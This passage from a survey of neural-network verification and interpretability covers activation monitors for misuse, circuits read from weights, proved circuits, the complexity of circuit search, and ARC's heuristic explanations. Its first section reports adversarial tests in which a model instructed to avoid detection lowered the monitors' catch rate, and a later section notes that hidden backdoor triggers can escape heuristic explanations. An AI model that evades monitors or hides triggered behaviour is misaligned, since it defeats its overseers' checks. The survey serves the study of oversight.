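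The rules did worse on ordinary conversations than this suggests, raising false alarms on 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, and 0.8% of those from a dataset of everyday dialogues. A simpler classifier, which Rozenfeld and colleagues trained on whole categories of misuse instead of concepts, raised false alarms on only 3% of the UltraChat conversations. But it raised them on an average of 7% of the harmless conversations about similar topics, which was worse than the rules. The rules were better than the classifier at distinguishing phishing from harmless talk about phishing, but they weren't more precise in general.

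Long conversations make false alarms more likely, since a concept counts as present if the detector mistakenly reports it anywhere in the window. If a detector makes this mistake on one token in 10,000, independently each time, it will do so at least once in 18% of 2,000-token conversations.

Adversarial tests provide the strongest argument for monitoring activations. When harmless chatter surrounded the harmful text, GPT-4 reading the transcript caught at most 55% of cases in each category, while the rules caught at least 86%. But when the model had instructions to avoid detection, the rules caught only 71% of tax scams and GPT-4 caught 91%. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave to future work attacks on the detectors themselves, in which the model does harm without activating the expected concepts. Even a complete set of rules would miss such an attack, because their inputs would all be zero.

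### Reading formulas from weights

Separate detectors might be unnecessary if a network's own weights contained readable logic. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit look for such logic mainly by recording whether each weight is positive, negative or close to zero.

A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two bits as $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, which is 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The trained networks usually spread each AND over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several ANDs. The set of neurons that computes one AND is called its code. Both inputs of an AND have positive weights to the same neurons, so an analyst can find the AND by looking for inputs with matching weight patterns.

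Suppose that neurons 4 and 10 compute $x_3 \land x_6$, while neurons 10 and 12 compute $x_2 \land x_4$. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1, neuron 10 computes $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and fires even though neither AND is true, because it adds the inputs from both pairs. Neurons 4 and 12 stay at 0, so an output that needs both neurons of a code is still correct. As a network has to compute more ANDs, the codes overlap more, and eventually these errors can activate a whole code. Adler and colleagues found that accuracy broke down when there was no longer room for the codes, and that the networks didn't seem to have another method.

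Most of the researchers' evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, trained on DNFs and a few other tasks. For DNFs without negations and for a simple one-dimensional vision task, they extracted the whole computation from the weights, without running the network. For deeper networks, they offer a framework and a few early results, including one for a network with an extra layer before the hidden one.

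A formula found this way still needs checking, because trained weights are not exactly 0 or 1 and the overlapping codes add noise. Comparing the formula with the network takes only 65,536 runs when there are 16 inputs, but a few hundred inputs require a solver like those in the fifth section.

### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) reverse-engineers a small transformer that predicts whether any assignment satisfies a given CNF. The CNF is written out as text and has ten two-literal clauses and up to five variables. The transformer has two blocks, each with an attention layer and a layer of ordinary neurons, and reached 99.76% accuracy on formulas it had not seen.

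The first block collects the two literals of each clause in one place. In the second block, the answer depends almost entirely on 34 of 512 neurons. All 34 push the answer towards "satisfiable", and each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, and the network appears to have learned to try them all, although faster methods exist.

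Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron fires if the formula is true under at least one assignment on the neuron's list. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron, because certain neurons become less active when some assignments satisfy the formula. The table gives upper limits, with 95% confidence, on how often each description was wrong.

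| | Lists of assignments | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Wrong about the network's answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simpler description is worse at predicting the neurons but better at predicting the answer. This is possible because a single active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so mistakes about individual neurons often don't change the predicted answer.

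Calling a neuron on or off is also only a rough description, because its activation can take many values. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as on if its activation was above 0.5. To test the descriptions inside the network, they replaced the real activations with predicted ones, but they had to set each "on" neuron to 2. Without this boost, the answer changed for 13.5% of formulas with the lists and 24.9% with the trees.

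The simpler description is easy to check for every formula, because it is correct exactly when each of the 32 assignments is on at least one neuron's list. A missing assignment might be the only one that satisfies some formula. But this would be a proof only about the description, and the evidence that the network matches the description comes from random samples. For the first block, the predicted clauses matched in all of about 80,000 test formulas, which by the $3/N$ rule from the first section puts the error rate on similar formulas below 0.004%. These samples are a tiny share of the up to $10^{20}$ possible formulas, since each of a formula's 20 literals has ten options.

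### Programs that stand in for transformers

Jiang and colleagues verify programs that behave like transformers, without using a network's weights. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language for counting how often a condition has held so far in a sequence. For example, a string of brackets is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. A C-RASP program can express this with two counters and two conditions. The language can express majority but not parity, which fits evidence that transformers don't learn parity.

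Jiang and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that already has verification tools. The tools can prove, for strings of every length, that two programs accept the same strings or that one accepts only strings the other accepts. In general, questions about C-RASP programs are undecidable too, so a tool may never finish. But on the benchmarks they tried, learning a program and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

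The programs come from a search that fits them to examples, not from a trained transformer. Existing translations from transformers to such programs work only for an idealised class of transformers. A proof about a program therefore applies to a real model only if someone also shows that the two agree. Agreement on most inputs isn't enough, as the previous section explained.

### Circuits with guarantees

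Interpretability researchers call a set of a network's components a "circuit" if it produces some behaviour on its own. The components can be neurons or, in image networks, filters that detect a pattern at every position. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off every other component, for instance by setting its output to 0, and comparing the result with the full network's output on sample inputs.

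In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with a proof. They join the network to a copy in which only the circuit is active and feed both the same input. A verifier must then prove that, for every input close to one of three chosen images, the two scores for the correct class differ by at most a fixed amount. They start with the whole network and go through its components one at a time, removing each one if the proof still succeeds without it.

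The table compares circuits found this way with circuits tested only on the three images themselves. The sizes are averages over at least 100 circuits per task. The aircraft network predicts a number instead of a class, so its proof compares the two predictions.

| Task | Components in the network | Allowed change per pixel | Size of tested circuits | Tested circuits that hold for all nearby inputs | Size of proved circuits | Time per proved circuit |
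|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper counts 31 neurons in the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

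Most of the tested circuits matched the network on the sampled images but not on some inputs very close to them. Adding a few components fixed this. Matching a network on samples is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains it, even for inputs that look identical to the samples.

The proofs cover small regions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. The region for a traffic sign is narrower than one step, so the original photograph is the only 8-bit image in it. The region around a digit contains at least $3^{784}$ images, or about $10^{374}$, but they would all look the same to a person.

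Larger regions need larger circuits. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05, the average circuit had 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For aircraft taxiing, a change of 0.01 required 7.9 of the 8 filters on average, so the circuit was almost always the entire network and did not show which filters mattered.

The main experiments also didn't guarantee that the circuit gives the same answer as the network. They limited how much one class's score could differ between the two, to 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs, but another class could still score higher. In a separate experiment on digits, Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to keep the highest score, and the circuits proved to meet this requirement averaged 12 neurons.

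None of these networks is a language model, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

### Why small circuits are hard to find

Removing literals from an implicant one at a time leads to a prime implicant because adding a literal to an implicant always gives another implicant. Circuits lack this property, as an example from Hadad and colleagues shows. A network has two inputs and outputs the XOR of six components:

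$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

The repeated components cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also outputs $x_2$, and removing any one of its components makes it wrong. Yet $v_1$ alone is enough. A search that removes one component at a time stops at three components, because reaching $v_1$ requires removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together.

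Hadad and colleagues prove that, under a stricter test, a search that removes components one at a time ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. The test lets the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on a range of inputs at least as wide as the one being checked, instead of setting them to 0. The proof also needs a further technical condition, which together with the test ensures that adding components to a correct circuit never makes it wrong. The search may still miss a smaller circuit made of different components.

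*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard such searches are in the worst case for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. The table gives some of its results.

| Question | For one given input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most $k$ neurons that gives the network's answer? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
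| Can removing at most $k$ neurons change the answer? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the answer survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit gives the network's answer and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Polynomial time | Open |

Deciding whether a network contains a small circuit that works on every input is complete for the same complexity class as minimising a DNF. A SAT solver can search for a circuit that works on one input, but this method doesn't carry over directly to circuits that must work on every input. Finding small circuits remains hard even for networks with few layers, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation.

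The question in the last row is easy because a binary search answers it. If we remove neurons one by one in any fixed order, the network's answer must change at some step, since we assume it gives a different answer once all of them are removed. The search finds such a step in about 20 runs for a million neurons. The neurons that remain just before this change form a circuit, but many of them may be unnecessary.

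Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods for finding circuits often succeed at this easier task and fail at the harder ones. This would explain why researchers find circuits that work on their test inputs but not elsewhere, or that contain unnecessary parts. A trained network could have structure that makes the search easy, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Language models contain layers of this kind, so searching among their individual neurons has the same problem.

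### Explanations weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to verify the behaviour of neural networks, considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, for reasons it gives in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A proof must account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. If nobody can show that such an interaction is harmless, the proof must use the worst case. These worst cases add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

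ARC points to an experiment in which Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. Trying every input gave the tightest bound but required the longest proof. Shorter proofs, which relied on an understanding of the network, gave looser bounds.

Proving that something has no hidden structure is especially hard. Mathematicians expect one tenth of the digits of π to be 0, because they know no reason for any digit to be more common, but nobody has proved it. ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks. A "heuristic explanation" gives a best estimate by treating the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and the estimate changes if someone finds a new one. For the small transformer, ARC's estimates of accuracy were much closer to the truth than the proved limits.

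ARC measures how good an explanation is by adding two kinds of surprise, both in bits. One is the number of coincidences the explanation itself relies on, and the other is how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates in which two halves read the same eight inputs and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random but outputs 1 on all 256 rows of its truth table.

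| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, we treat each row as a random bit that happened to be 1, which takes one bit to encode. An OR of two independent random bits is 1 three quarters of the time, so once we notice the OR, each row takes only $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits. The last line completes the explanation, because the gates match so that one input of the OR is the negation of the other, and the OR of anything and its negation is 1.

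The best explanation here is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that to be true in general. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best available explanation might treat the output as random.

The main weakness for safety is that an estimate can be accurate and still miss the danger. For the flawed 60-input classifier from the first section, an explanation that ignored the trigger would estimate a failure rate of zero and be wrong by less than a trillionth. A proof would have to rule the trigger out, whereas a heuristic explanation assumes there is no trigger until somebody finds one. Its conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the search for structure, and ARC says it hopes that search can be thorough enough.

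ARC proposes to fix this by fitting the explanation while the model trains, so that the explanation can take account of everything training puts into the model, including any backdoor. When ARC published this proposal, it was still designing the algorithms, and its worked examples were the eight-input circuit and the small transformer.
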